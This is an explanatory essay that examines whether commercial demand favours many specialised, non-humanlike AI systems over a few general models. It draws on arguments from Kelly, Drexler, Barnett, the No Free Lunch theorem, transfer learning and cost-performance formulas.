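# Special-purpose AI: why commercial use may favour many non-humanlike systems, and how far they have spread

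## What special-purpose AI is and how a system can be unlike a human

Special-purpose AI, also called narrow AI, is software built or adapted to perform one task or a small family of related tasks, such as ranking web pages, playing chess or checking card payments for fraud. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can perform many different tasks without being rebuilt for each. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Businesses buy both kinds of AI. Some writers expect commercial use to produce many specialised systems that have little in common with a human mind, because a firm that wants a task done has no obvious reason to pay for a humanlike mind. Others expect a few general-purpose models to take over most of that work.

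A fraud model for card payments shows how special-purpose AI can differ from a humanlike system. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the payments company Ant International. For each payment, the model takes in the past transactions of the user, the card and the device, the details of the current payment, and a numerical summary of the user's links to other users. It outputs a risk score, which other software combines with the company's rules to decide what to do about the payment. The whole process has to finish within 250 milliseconds. In a live test from June to October 2026, the company split payments at random between this model and two older ones. The loss rate was about 38% lower than under the older model built from decision trees. All three were fraud models, so the test doesn't show how a chatbot would have done.

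A chatbot can explain what a chargeback is, draft a letter disputing one, and plan a holiday. It can also score payments for fraud if someone writes the transaction out as text. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three general models, since replaced by newer versions, on 16,140 transactions from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Given only the current transaction, all three scored 14 to 18 points below a specialised classifier on F1, a measure that combines the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent with the share of fraud caught. They also took about a second per payment, while the classifier took less than a tenth of a second. When the researchers added each customer's recent payments and correction rules tested against past fraud, all three models beat the classifier by 3 to 8 points. The best model was 3.8 points ahead of a version of the classifier that the researchers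 kept retraining, a lead that could be chance. The researchers' design keeps the classifier to screen every payment quickly and sends only the risky or doubtful ones to the general model.

### From general models to special ones, and the blurred line between them

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit many examples. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer. Training has a large upfront cost, while inference adds a cost with every use. For example, a company that scores every card payment runs inference each time a customer pays.

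Developers use two techniques, fine-tuning and distillation, to turn general models into specialised ones. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a general model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images. Distillation is training a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself make the best models better. Since both techniques can derive a special-purpose system from a general one, anyone counting systems has to decide whether a fine-tuned language model that only reads invoices is a new special-purpose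 system or another use of the general model.

The line between narrow and general AI is also hard to draw in other ways. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as a system for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks". Yet they class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose, reasoning that scientists can adapt such models to many tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact and where small molecules bind. A drug company could just as reasonably call it a narrow system for predicting molecular structure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow, although driving through a city involves seeing, predicting and planning.

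Payments firms have been moving from single-task models towards broader ones. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, long used separate models for preventing fraud, getting more legitimate payments authorised and personalising the checkout page. In 2025 it announced a single payments model, trained on tens of billions of transactions, for use across its products. The Ant International model also chooses the channel through which a payment should go. It has about 7 billion parameters, of which roughly 1.7 billion are active for any one task, and Han and colleagues found that its pretraining on one merchant's payment histories carried over to another merchant. So a special-purpose system need not be small or be trained from scratch for each job. Such a model handles a wider range of tasks than the single-task models it replaces, but a narrower range than a chatbot.

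### Three senses of human likeness

A system's narrowness depends on how many tasks it performs. Human likeness is separate, and people use the phrase for at least three properties. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how the knowledge inside language models may differ from human knowledge, similarly notes that the "alienness" of AI can refer to several different properties.

A system can resemble people in its range of abilities, doing most of what a person can do and being good and bad at roughly the same things. It can resemble them in its internal processing, in which case it should tend to make the mistakes people make. It can also resemble them in outward form and manner, with a face, a voice or a conversational style. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make much the same distinction between the last two. They call an intelligence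 outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same cognitive mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions, tests only outward familiarity, and only in conversation.

A system can score high in one of these senses and low in another:

| System | Range of abilities | Processing and errors | Outward form and manner |
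|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud scorer | One task, or a few related ones | Unlike a person's | A number |
| Chess program | One game | Unlike a person's | Moves on a board |
| Voice deepfake | Imitating speech | Unlike a person's | Very close to one real person |
| Chatbot | Very wide, with an unhuman mix of strengths and gaps | Similar in some respects, odd in others | Fluent conversation |

Software for making deepfakes, which are AI-generated recordings of things a person never said, has a very narrow use, but it is designed to produce output that passes for a human being. Customers also pay for resemblance to a person when they buy AI companions, which simulate a personal relationship with the user. Developers may build these companions on general models, but they adapt them to that one use.

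General models can also be strange. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. One language model answered "sugar cube" and explained that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model, which produces intermediate steps before its answer, correctly answered "coffee bean". The example is an illustration adapted from real responses and is little evidence of how common such errors are. But it suggests that particular oddities can disappear with the next kind of model, which is a reason to be careful with any list of bizarre AI errors.

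Better evidence of a lasting difference comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image classifier choose the wrong label. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people do not perceive. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on this finding to suggest that a classifier usually reaches the same answer as a person but in a different way, and so fails in different cases. They prefer this interpretation to that of critics who take adversarial examples as proof that the classifiers never learned the concepts at all. People make comparable errors when they see optical illusions, and nobody counts those as proof that humans lack intelligence.

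### Why one scale misleads

Much writing about AI ranks all systems on a single scale, from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil described narrow AI as performing "a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence to perform", often faster than people do. He expected narrow systems to broaden step by step until they had humanlike flexibility. In 2014, Nick Bostrom granted that software already beat people in many narrow domains, but held that the profound issues begin only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". On this view, special-purpose systems are an early stage on the way to more general ones, and one would expect the market to stop using them.

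As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed in a 1984 paper, *The structure of the space of possible minds*, that researchers classify systems by what they can and cannot do, instead of dividing the world into things with minds and things without. The result would be a space of many dimensions, with gaps in it and "not two but many extremes". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in this space the minds that evolved on Earth, those that could have evolved but did not, extraterrestrial minds, and every form of AI that people might build. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences places all of humanity in one tiny dot in such a space, because members of a species that reproduces sexually cannot differ very much from one another. If that is right, a designer who is not deliberately trying to build a humanlike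 system will probably not build one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", with superhuman and subhuman abilities in the same system, and that it need never pass through a broadly humanlike stage. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They argue that there is no neutral way to sort and weigh the many possible goals and environments, so any single score depends on a choice of weights, and another equally defensible choice would rank the same systems differently. Using humans as the yardstick does not solve this, because humans too are good at a particular selection of things. People learn language easily, reason badly about abstract propositions, and cannot detect electrical fields in water.

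As its proponents acknowledge, the argument depends on how weakly different abilities are correlated, because a single score loses a lot of information only if the correlation is weak. If AI systems that did well on one kind of task reliably did well on the others, a rough ranking would be useful even though the weights were arbitrary. A more modest version of Bostrom's question about substitution also still matters. An employer considering replacing a clerk with software needs to know whether it covers the whole of the clerk's job, which is a question about breadth whether or not breadth can be measured on a single scale.

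Sloman's later work, which is more useful for thinking about commerce, paired the space of designs with a space of niches, or sets of requirements that a design can meet well or badly. No design is best in every niche, and comparing two designs usually reveals trade-offs. The job a buyer needs done is a niche in this sense. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, drew on Sloman to predict a "zoo of highly diverse AI machines", each with as much intelligence as its task needs. In an analogy the article borrowed from Margaret Boden, engineers understand how birds fly and could build ever more faithful copies of them, but the cost would keep rising, and aeroplanes, helicopters and paragliders already do the work. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, similarly wrote of the "speciation" of AI as systems fill niches in the economy.

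Both articles also expressed doubt that general AI would arrive soon, and general-purpose models have since advanced much faster than either predicted. The point about cost does not depend on that forecast. However, the flight analogy better supports the claim that AI systems can be unlike humans than the claim that there will be many different kinds. Aeroplanes do not flap their wings, but one model of airliner serves hundreds of routes, and its freight version differs mainly in the equipment fixed to the floor.

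### The claim in four steps

The case for many specialised, non-humanlike systems has several versions. Kevin Kelly based his on engineering trade-offs, and Eric Drexler based his on the idea of AI as a collection of services. The case consists of four claims, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. Buyers pay for function. Firms choose AI for what it does and what it costs, and will pay little extra for resemblance to a person. Prices, contracts and firms' stated reasons for buying bear on this. Sales of AI companions count against it, at least in that corner of the market.

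2. Specialised systems supply many functions better or more cheaply than general ones. The evidence here is tests that run both kinds of system on the same inputs, together with measurements of price, energy and delay. The cost of building the specialist belongs in the sum. A model that is cheap to run pays off only above its break-even volume, the number of uses at which the savings have repaid that cost. Set-up matters as well, as the Coinbase test shows, where the same general models lost or won depending on the information they received.

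3. These systems are not human-like. For range of abilities this is true almost by definition. For processing and errors it takes laboratory work that gives people and machines the same material and compares their mistakes, since two solvers can have equal scores and fail on entirely different items.

4. As a result, many different systems spread. Counts of software and machines in use bear on this, as do surveys of firms and records of the models that organisations run. A survey's adoption rate, the share of firms that report using a technology, is weak evidence of variety, because a hundred products from a hundred vendors may all run on the same underlying model.

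Evidence that AI systems are unlike humans, or that specialised systems outperform general ones, is easily mistaken for evidence that firms will use many systems. A laboratory finding that machines see or decide differently from people does not show how many systems there will be, since general models may differ from people just as much. Businesses that care only about function could use three or four general-purpose models that are very unlike humans. Even if a specialised system performed best on every task, firms might not run many of them. A firm with forty small tasks might prefer one general model that is slightly worse at all of them to forty systems that somebody has to build, check and keep up to date.

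## Arguments from limited resources for specialists over generalists

Every AI system has limited parameters, training examples, computing time and energy. If resources used for one task are unavailable for others, a system that concentrates on a single task should outperform an equally large system that covers hundreds. This is the main theoretical reason to expect specialised systems to do many jobs better or more cheaply. The argument is weaker if tasks can share resources, or if the generalist has more resources than the specialist.

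### Kelly's trade-offs and a reply

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the argument for general readers in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website, The Technium. He applied an engineering rule to minds: "You cannot optimize every dimension." He wrote that someone could build a mind that did many things passably, but specialised agents would do each of them better. He supported this mostly with examples. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is not very intelligent in most other ways. Machines can collectively outrun and outlift people, yet 200 years after the industrial revolution no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expected AI to develop in the same way, with engineers building many narrow kinds of thinking for specific jobs and later combining some of them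 into larger systems.

Another of Kelly's reasons for expecting these minds to be unlike ours was that real computers have limited time and memory. With unlimited amounts of both, any computer could in theory imitate any other. Without them, he thought, only something very like brain tissue could run very humanlike thought at a useful speed. Growing such tissue would be expensive, and the closer it came to a real brain, the more sensible it would be to have a baby instead. Chatbots now imitate human conversation quickly on ordinary silicon chips, so the argument no longer applies to outward manner, though it may still apply to internal processing.

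The trade-off rule compares systems with equal resources, so it doesn't apply when the generalist has far more. A modern phone does arithmetic faster than a 1970s pocket calculator, even though the calculator did nothing else, because the phone has much more computing power.

A blogger who signs as Kaura replied to Kelly, and to the writer Erik Hoel, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Hoel had argued that improving one mental ability usually worsens another, and that a broad intelligence would therefore lose to narrower rivals. Kaura accepts that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that many limits on human brains are accidents of biology. A larger brain would use more energy and have trouble fitting through the birth canal. A data centre also needs power and cooling, but birth does not limit its size. Much smaller nerve cells would fire at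 random. Evolution also favoured people who got on well in groups, which sometimes works against clear reasoning.

Kaura also points out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Savants, who are usually brilliant at one thing and struggle with much else, are exceptions, but even some savants function well in general, which would be odd if the trade-offs were built into thinking itself. A machine might also switch its modules on and off to suit the task, which would make some trade-offs temporary. Finally, a generalist need not outperform the specialists if it can use their outputs better than people can. If that is right, specialised systems could stay in use, with general models as their main users.

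Kaura was writing about whether an AI could outwit humanity, but in a market a general system would also compete with specialised software. It might surpass people at most things and still be worse at spotting card fraud than software built for the purpose. One reader of the post objected that some limits do bind machines: sorting a list of N items, for example, takes on the order of N log N comparisons, however clever the sorter. But such limits apply to specialists and generalists alike, so they give neither an advantage.

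### Whether people are general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are not a general intelligence, though they are the usual example of one. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving about and making sense of what they see, so these tasks feel easy even though they are hard for computers. Chess feels hard to people, but it is fairly easy to write a program that plays much better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history. The paper concludes that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. People can learn a wide range of skills, but mostly ones close to those they evolved for, and they seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots.

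Suppose a system has an amount of energy E to spend on learning n tasks. If it divides the energy evenly, each task gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A system with the same energy that learns only ten tasks can spend E/10 on each. The researchers conclude that no finite system could do "literally anything computable" well. They add that planning problems can become intractable in the worst case, and that an agent built for a restricted set of environments can avoid many of those cases. They cite the protein-folding system AlphaFold as an example of what specialization can achieve, and suggest that folding proteins and folding laundry should be done by different AI systems.

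The division E/n assumes that learning one task doesn't help with learning the next, but a student who has learned Spanish has a head start in Italian. The case of infinitely many tasks also has little relevance to business, because no firm needs a system that can compute everything computable. A generalist that could do a few thousand kinds of office work would be general enough for most buyers.

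Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, had already argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. By general he meant an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He believes that human brains and today's large AI models come close to that. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis in a post that read only "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis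 In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are general in neither sense. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, which they doubt, its finite memory, time and attention would limit it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That is true, but the sliver contains nearly every task that people have ever paid for. Human brains share one basic design and, with different training, do all the jobs in an economy. The training does produce specialists, however, and an accountant and a surgeon cannot simply swap jobs. The paper's own proposal is similar. It proposes that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks. According to the paper, such a system would probably need generic knowledge learned from large amounts of unlabelled data. Developers would first build a very broad learner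 and then derive specialists from it, as they already do when they fine-tune a general model. The argument does not settle whether a customer would then see one product or hundreds, which is a commercial question.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Hassabis refers to the No Free Lunch theorem, as do Goldfeder and colleagues. David Wolpert and others proved several forms of the theorem in the 1990s, and people often cite it as proof that every problem needs its own specialised method.

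Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for classification, the task of attaching labels to inputs. A problem is a function that gives each input in a finite set X one label from a finite set Y. The learner sees the correct labels for some of the inputs and guesses the rest. If every possible function from X to Y counts equally, any learner will on average get (|Y| − 1)/|Y| of its guesses wrong, where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels that is one half, no better than tossing a coin.

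For example, three payments, A, B and C, that are each either genuine or fraudulent can be labelled in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Two learners see the labels of A and B and have to guess the label of C. One always guesses that C has the same label as B, and the other always guesses the opposite.

| A (seen) | B (seen) | C (hidden) | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| genuine | genuine | genuine | right | wrong |
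| genuine | genuine | fraud | wrong | right |
| genuine | fraud | genuine | wrong | right |
| genuine | fraud | fraud | right | wrong |
| fraud | genuine | genuine | right | wrong |
| fraud | genuine | fraud | wrong | right |
| fraud | fraud | genuine | wrong | right |
| fraud | fraud | fraud | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and so would any other learner be. Whatever labels the learner sees for A and B, exactly two of the eight functions fit them, one in which C is genuine and one in which it is fraudulent, so any guess about C is right for one of the two. There are four possible pairs of labels for A and B, which makes four correct guesses in total.

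On this reading, the theorem gives specialists no advantage. A method designed by fraud experts would also score four out of eight. It can do better only if its assumptions fit the payments that actually occur, and a general method whose assumptions fit those payments would do better too. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also presents a second version of the theorem, which is closer to the claim people usually want it to support. It states that for every learner there is some problem on which it does badly while another learner does perfectly. But the theorem gives no reason to think anyone needs that problem solved.

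The argument's weak point is that it counts every function equally. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If every sequence of colours were equally likely, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Nobody believes that, because the world has regularities. Suppose that, in the table, the two functions with the same label throughout have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. The first learner is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the second with probability 1/3.

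Kolmogorov complexity measures how regular a piece of data is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million ones in a row, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record. For a random string of n bits, the probability that a program at least k bits shorter can produce it is at most 2^(1−k), so the chance of saving 20 bits or more is at most about one in 524,000. Lattimore and Hutter proved that if functions are weighted by program length, so that simple ones are more likely than complex ones, some learner beats chance. They called this result "extremely weak" because it does not show how large the advantage is.

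Goldblum and colleagues tested the idea by using trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. For most datasets, the result was far shorter than random labels would allow. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned to predict the labels, although the tables had no spatial structure, and the researchers could prove limits on the networks' error rate on new data. The history of the field also supports the idea. Developers once used separate hand-designed methods for finding topics in documents and shapes in pictures, and now use transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, for both.

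This is a good answer to the claim that No Free Lunch proves generalists must fail. It is weaker evidence for general-purpose models, because the same type of network can be trained separately for each task. In the experiments with tables, each dataset had its own trained network. A company could likewise use transformers for fraud detection, pricing and stock control and still have three special-purpose systems.

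A general learner can also fail because its training data omits relevant cases. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that prefers simple rules and is trained only on the eight strings that start with 0 predicts 0 for every string, so it mislabels the other eight. A general model trained on most of the internet, but not on a particular factory's fault records, may make similar errors about that factory's faults.

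### When tasks help or hurt each other

If real tasks share structure, training one model on several of them can improve its performance on each, which researchers call positive transfer. For example, training Ant International's fraud model on one merchant's payment histories helped with another's. In negative transfer, training a model on some tasks makes it worse at another. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, this can happen because tasks compete for the same limited capacity or because they pull the same parameters in different directions during training.

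A model with only one adjustable number can show both effects. Suppose two tasks have ideal values for that number that are d apart. The training examples are noisy, so an estimate from one task's examples has an expected squared error of s. A shared model uses the average of the two estimates. Averaging halves the error from noise to s/2 if the two tasks' errors are independent, but it also moves the model d/2 away from each ideal, which adds d²/4. Sharing therefore helps when d²/4 + s/2 is less than s, which means d² is less than 2s.

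With s at 0.5 and ideals of 1 and 1.2, the shared model's error is 0.26, about half the 0.5 that separate models would have. If the ideals are 1 and −1, the shared error is 1.25, and separate models are much better. If the ideals are 1 and 1.2 but each task has fifty times as many examples, s falls to 0.01, and the shared error is 0.015 against 0.01 for separate models. Sharing is now slightly harmful, although the tasks are as alike as in the first case, because each has enough data of its own. On this reasoning, a small shop with a few hundred examples should gain most from a model that has learned from others' data, while a payments company with billions of past transactions has the best case for its own system.

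Real models have billions of parameters. If the input identifies the task, a model can use different parameters for different tasks, and the tasks conflict seriously only when there are too few parameters for all of them. A larger general model can therefore avoid much of the negative transfer that occurs in a smaller one, but it costs more to run.

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for a fixed model capacity, a model that concentrates on a few domains will beat a broad one in those domains and lose to it elsewhere. It argues that the specialist's lead grows as the broad model covers more domains, provided the domains are "sufficiently independent". The exact relationship depends on transfer between tasks, and the paper leaves it as an open question. The paper also conjectures that reliability multiplied by breadth cannot exceed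 a limit that rises with the computing budget. If so, a developer with a large enough budget can build a model that is both broader and more reliable than a specialist built on a small budget.

One demonstration is a language model of 37.5 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the best-known chatbots, that only analyses how beams bend and shear under load. All its outputs had the required structure, and it predicted the text of such analyses almost perfectly. The result shows that a very small model can learn a very narrow job, but not that a large model would do it worse. Outputs with the correct structure can also contain wrong numbers. The training examples came from conventional engineering software, which is even more specialised and was already reliable.

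### Models that specialise inside

Some of the largest general models use only some of their parameters on each input. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, picks 8 of 256 experts at a time. The experts and the router learn together during training, and nobody has to decide in advance that one expert will handle medicine and another law.

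Goldfeder and colleagues treat this design as an admission that breadth requires "internal specialization". In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the experts divide the work by subject. They gave five models material from fields including mathematics, medicine, law and programming, and recorded which experts processed it. Their measure of isolation is one minus the average similarity between the pattern of experts used for one subject and the patterns for the others. A model that used the same experts in the same proportions for every subject would score 0. On medical questions, the largest model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family scored 0.58, GLM-4.6 scored 0.39 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31. So the Qwen model sends different subjects to noticeably different experts, while DeepSeek-R1 shares its experts much more widely.

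Wang and colleagues call specialisation "necessary but not sufficient" for good performance. They suggest that isolation reduces negative transfer, and that wide sharing may help with questions that span disciplines but makes interference more likely in later fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest open models of its time, so if some division by subject is necessary, a good model apparently needs rather little of it.

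Mixture-of-experts models support the claim that using every parameter for every task is wasteful, but they are much weaker evidence that businesses will run many different systems. One developer trains all the experts together, and customers buy them as a single product, usually without knowing which experts were active. If a general model can get most of the benefit of specialisation internally, buyers have one less reason to look for separate specialists. Customers still pay for enough memory to hold the whole model, even when only a small part of it is active, whereas a system built for one narrow task can leave out the parameters it doesn't need.

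### The bitter lesson

In AI research, general methods have repeatedly beaten methods built around expert knowledge. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that this was the main lesson of 70 years of work. He wrote that building in human knowledge of a subject helps at first, but progress then stalls and methods that make better use of growing computing power take the lead. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

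Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with Sutton, although his argument seems to count against specialists. They distinguish specialised knowledge from specialised focus. As computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. Sutton's own examples fit this distinction. The program that beat Kasparov used a general method, search, but played only chess. His examples also favour the view that AI will be unlike people, since the losing approaches were often attempts to copy how researchers thought their own minds worked.

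The distinction does not prove that focus will remain valuable. Sutton's reasoning could also apply to the choice of training data, so that broad training overtakes training on one subject, much as learned features overtook hand-designed ones. Developers can also use a prompt to focus a general model without training a new one, as they did with the general models that won the Coinbase test.

### Performance per unit of cost

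Even if a large general model can equal a specialist, it may use far more energy to do so. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, want developers to aim for sufficient performance in one domain at the lowest cost, instead of maximum generality. Out of all available models M, they would choose the one with the highest value of

P(M) / (E(M) + λC(M))

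Here P is performance in the chosen domain, E is the energy the model uses over its lifetime, including training and inference, and C is its economic cost. The weight λ depends on the conditions of deployment and sets how heavily cost counts relative to energy. Under this formula, a small model can score higher than a much larger one that is slightly more accurate. The proposed system would use a small general model to break up each request and pass the parts to specialists.

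The formula makes the large assumption that buyers will trade performance against cost at a constant rate, so that halving both leaves a model equally attractive. A coin toss would score higher than any real model, because it sorts payments into genuine and fraudulent with 50% accuracy at almost no cost. Belova and colleagues clearly intend the model to be good enough for the job, but the formula doesn't include that requirement. The ratio also undervalues improvements when accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy raises P by only about 1%, but it halves the number of errors, which may matter much more to a bank.

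The formula also evaluates one domain at a time, so it is unclear how much of a general model's cost to count in each. Suppose a general model costs 1,000 units over its lifetime, counting energy and money together, and scores 90 in a domain where a specialist costs 10 units and scores 95. If the general model's whole cost is counted in that one domain, its ratio is 0.09 against the specialist's 9.5. If the cost is split equally across 200 domains, the general model's share is 5 units and its ratio is 18. The ranking therefore depends on how the cost is divided. The formula also leaves out the work of connecting specialists to one another, although Belova and colleagues list "coordination overhead" among the main risks of their plan.

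*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) instead plots each system's performance against its resource use. The frontier consists of the systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on the other, and each system is scored by its distance from that frontier. A coin toss might be on the frontier because it uses so few resources, but a bank that has to catch 95% of fraud would look for the system that does so with the fewest resources, whether specialised or general. The paper would also count the energy used to train large models. The buyer of a general model would still have to decide how much of that energy to attribute to fraud detection.

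## Arguments from markets about what buyers pay for

A company that buys translation software gains nothing if the program can also play chess. Developers may therefore build a separate product for each task, or they may find it cheaper to cover all the tasks with one general model. Some buyers may want a system that resembles the worker it replaces.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of AI as services instead of minds. A service is a task that a system does for a person or another program. Drexler expected developers to build largely separate systems for jobs such as translating languages, proving theorems and designing aircraft. Each would call on narrower services.

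He named this model comprehensive AI services, because the collection could eventually do almost any task. Its general intelligence would be its ability to develop new services. When a customer needed a new task done, AI systems for research and development would build a product to do it, and the product would not need the ability to invent anything.

Drexler thought people picture advanced AI as a mind because the only high intelligence they know evolved to guide living things through life. His comparison of evolved and engineered systems includes these points:

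| | Evolved minds | Engineered AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Basis for learning | The individual's experience | Pooled data |
| Spread of knowledge | Teaching and imitation | Copying files |
| Necessary skills | Those needed for life in general | Those needed for one task |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Fitness for purpose |

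The last two rows matter most for the market. An animal that is very good at finding food but cannot avoid predators will die, while a program that is very good at translation and does nothing else may sell very well. The row on learning is less favourable to his conclusion, because an engineered system can pick up human habits unintentionally when the pooled data come from people.

Drexler also argued that optimising a system for a bounded task, meaning one with a limited scope and a clear end, makes it more focused. Some writers on AI safety assumed instead that improving a system's performance would loosen the limits on its behaviour. If customers pay for translated pages and care about speed, developers have a reason to remove any computation that doesn't improve the translations, since it costs money and causes delay. Drexler said that optimised components would therefore have no spare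 computing time for unrelated aims such as world domination.

This argument works only if the developer is optimising for one bounded task. A company that sells the same subscription to millions of people optimises for thousands of purposes, so very little of the model's ability is wasted. A system focused on one task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler himself held that extensive knowledge of the world can improve translation. A program that knows how mortgages work, for example, is less likely to mistranslate a loan contract.

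He thought a unified agent with humanlike, self-directed abilities would add little value. Buyers want AI to drive a car, design a spacecraft or care for a patient, and no single service needs the combined abilities of them all. Separate products also let developers test a vision component by itself, reuse it elsewhere, and have one system criticise another's proposals. He expected curiosity and old ambitions to keep people working on humanlike agents, and thought somebody would probably build general agents unless others prevented it. But he did not think economic or military competition required humanlike ones.

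For broad jobs, Drexler recommended combining focused abilities. A driving system that learns only from roads will seldom see a child chasing a ball, so it would do better to draw on a separate model of human behaviour that has learned from places like playgrounds, where such scenes are common. The example also supports the case for general-purpose models, because the driving system benefits from knowledge gained outside driving, which a single model that learned from roads, playgrounds and everything else could also have.

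He doubted that training one undifferentiated system on tasks as different as driving and witty conversation would work well, because researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar games. General models have since learned a much wider range of tasks than he expected from one system. Also, the less each service can do, the harder it is to combine many of them into something that competes with one capable agent.

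### Barnett's reply and the cost of development

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an ancestor of today's chatbots. More than four years later, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the report had missed the importance of general models. He read it as suggesting that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as possible, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. That approach is reasonable when training takes little computing power, but very wasteful when a good model takes around 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

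Barnett illustrated this with invented figures. In one case, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion. In the other, a developer spends $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. For n tasks, the total in billions of dollars is 1,000n in the first case and 999 + n in the second.

| Tasks | Separate systems | One general model, adapted | Average per task with the general model |
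|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | About $101 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | About $11 billion |

Building separate systems costs the same as using one general model for a single task, but about 91 times as much for a hundred tasks. With separate systems, nobody would automate a task worth less than $1 trillion, whereas once the general model exists, it makes sense to automate any task worth more than $1 billion. Sharing the cost of development can therefore increase the number of specialised products. It could also lead to many tasks being automated quickly, rather than slowly from the cheapest to the most expensive, although Barnett thought the speed was debatable.

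The result depends heavily on the assumption that a separate system costs about as much as the general model. If each separate system cost $5 billion, the general model would become cheaper only at 250 tasks. Many existing specialized systems, such as fraud models built from decision trees, cost a tiny fraction of what a leading language model costs. However, a developer that had already built the general model for other purposes would compare only the $5 billion cost of a separate system with the $1 billion cost of adapting the general model.

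Drexler had similarly argued that if N copies of a system use the same training, the training cost per copy falls in proportion to 1/N. Barnett extended this argument from copies of one product to different products. He also concluded that only a few companies could supply the best general models because of the high upfront cost.

He still expected specialisation when companies run the models, because a general model costs more per use. After fine-tuning a model for a task, a company will want to shrink it as far as acceptable performance allows, which depends on the task. An AI system that ran a company might need to be extremely general, but a translation system could probably work with much less computing power.

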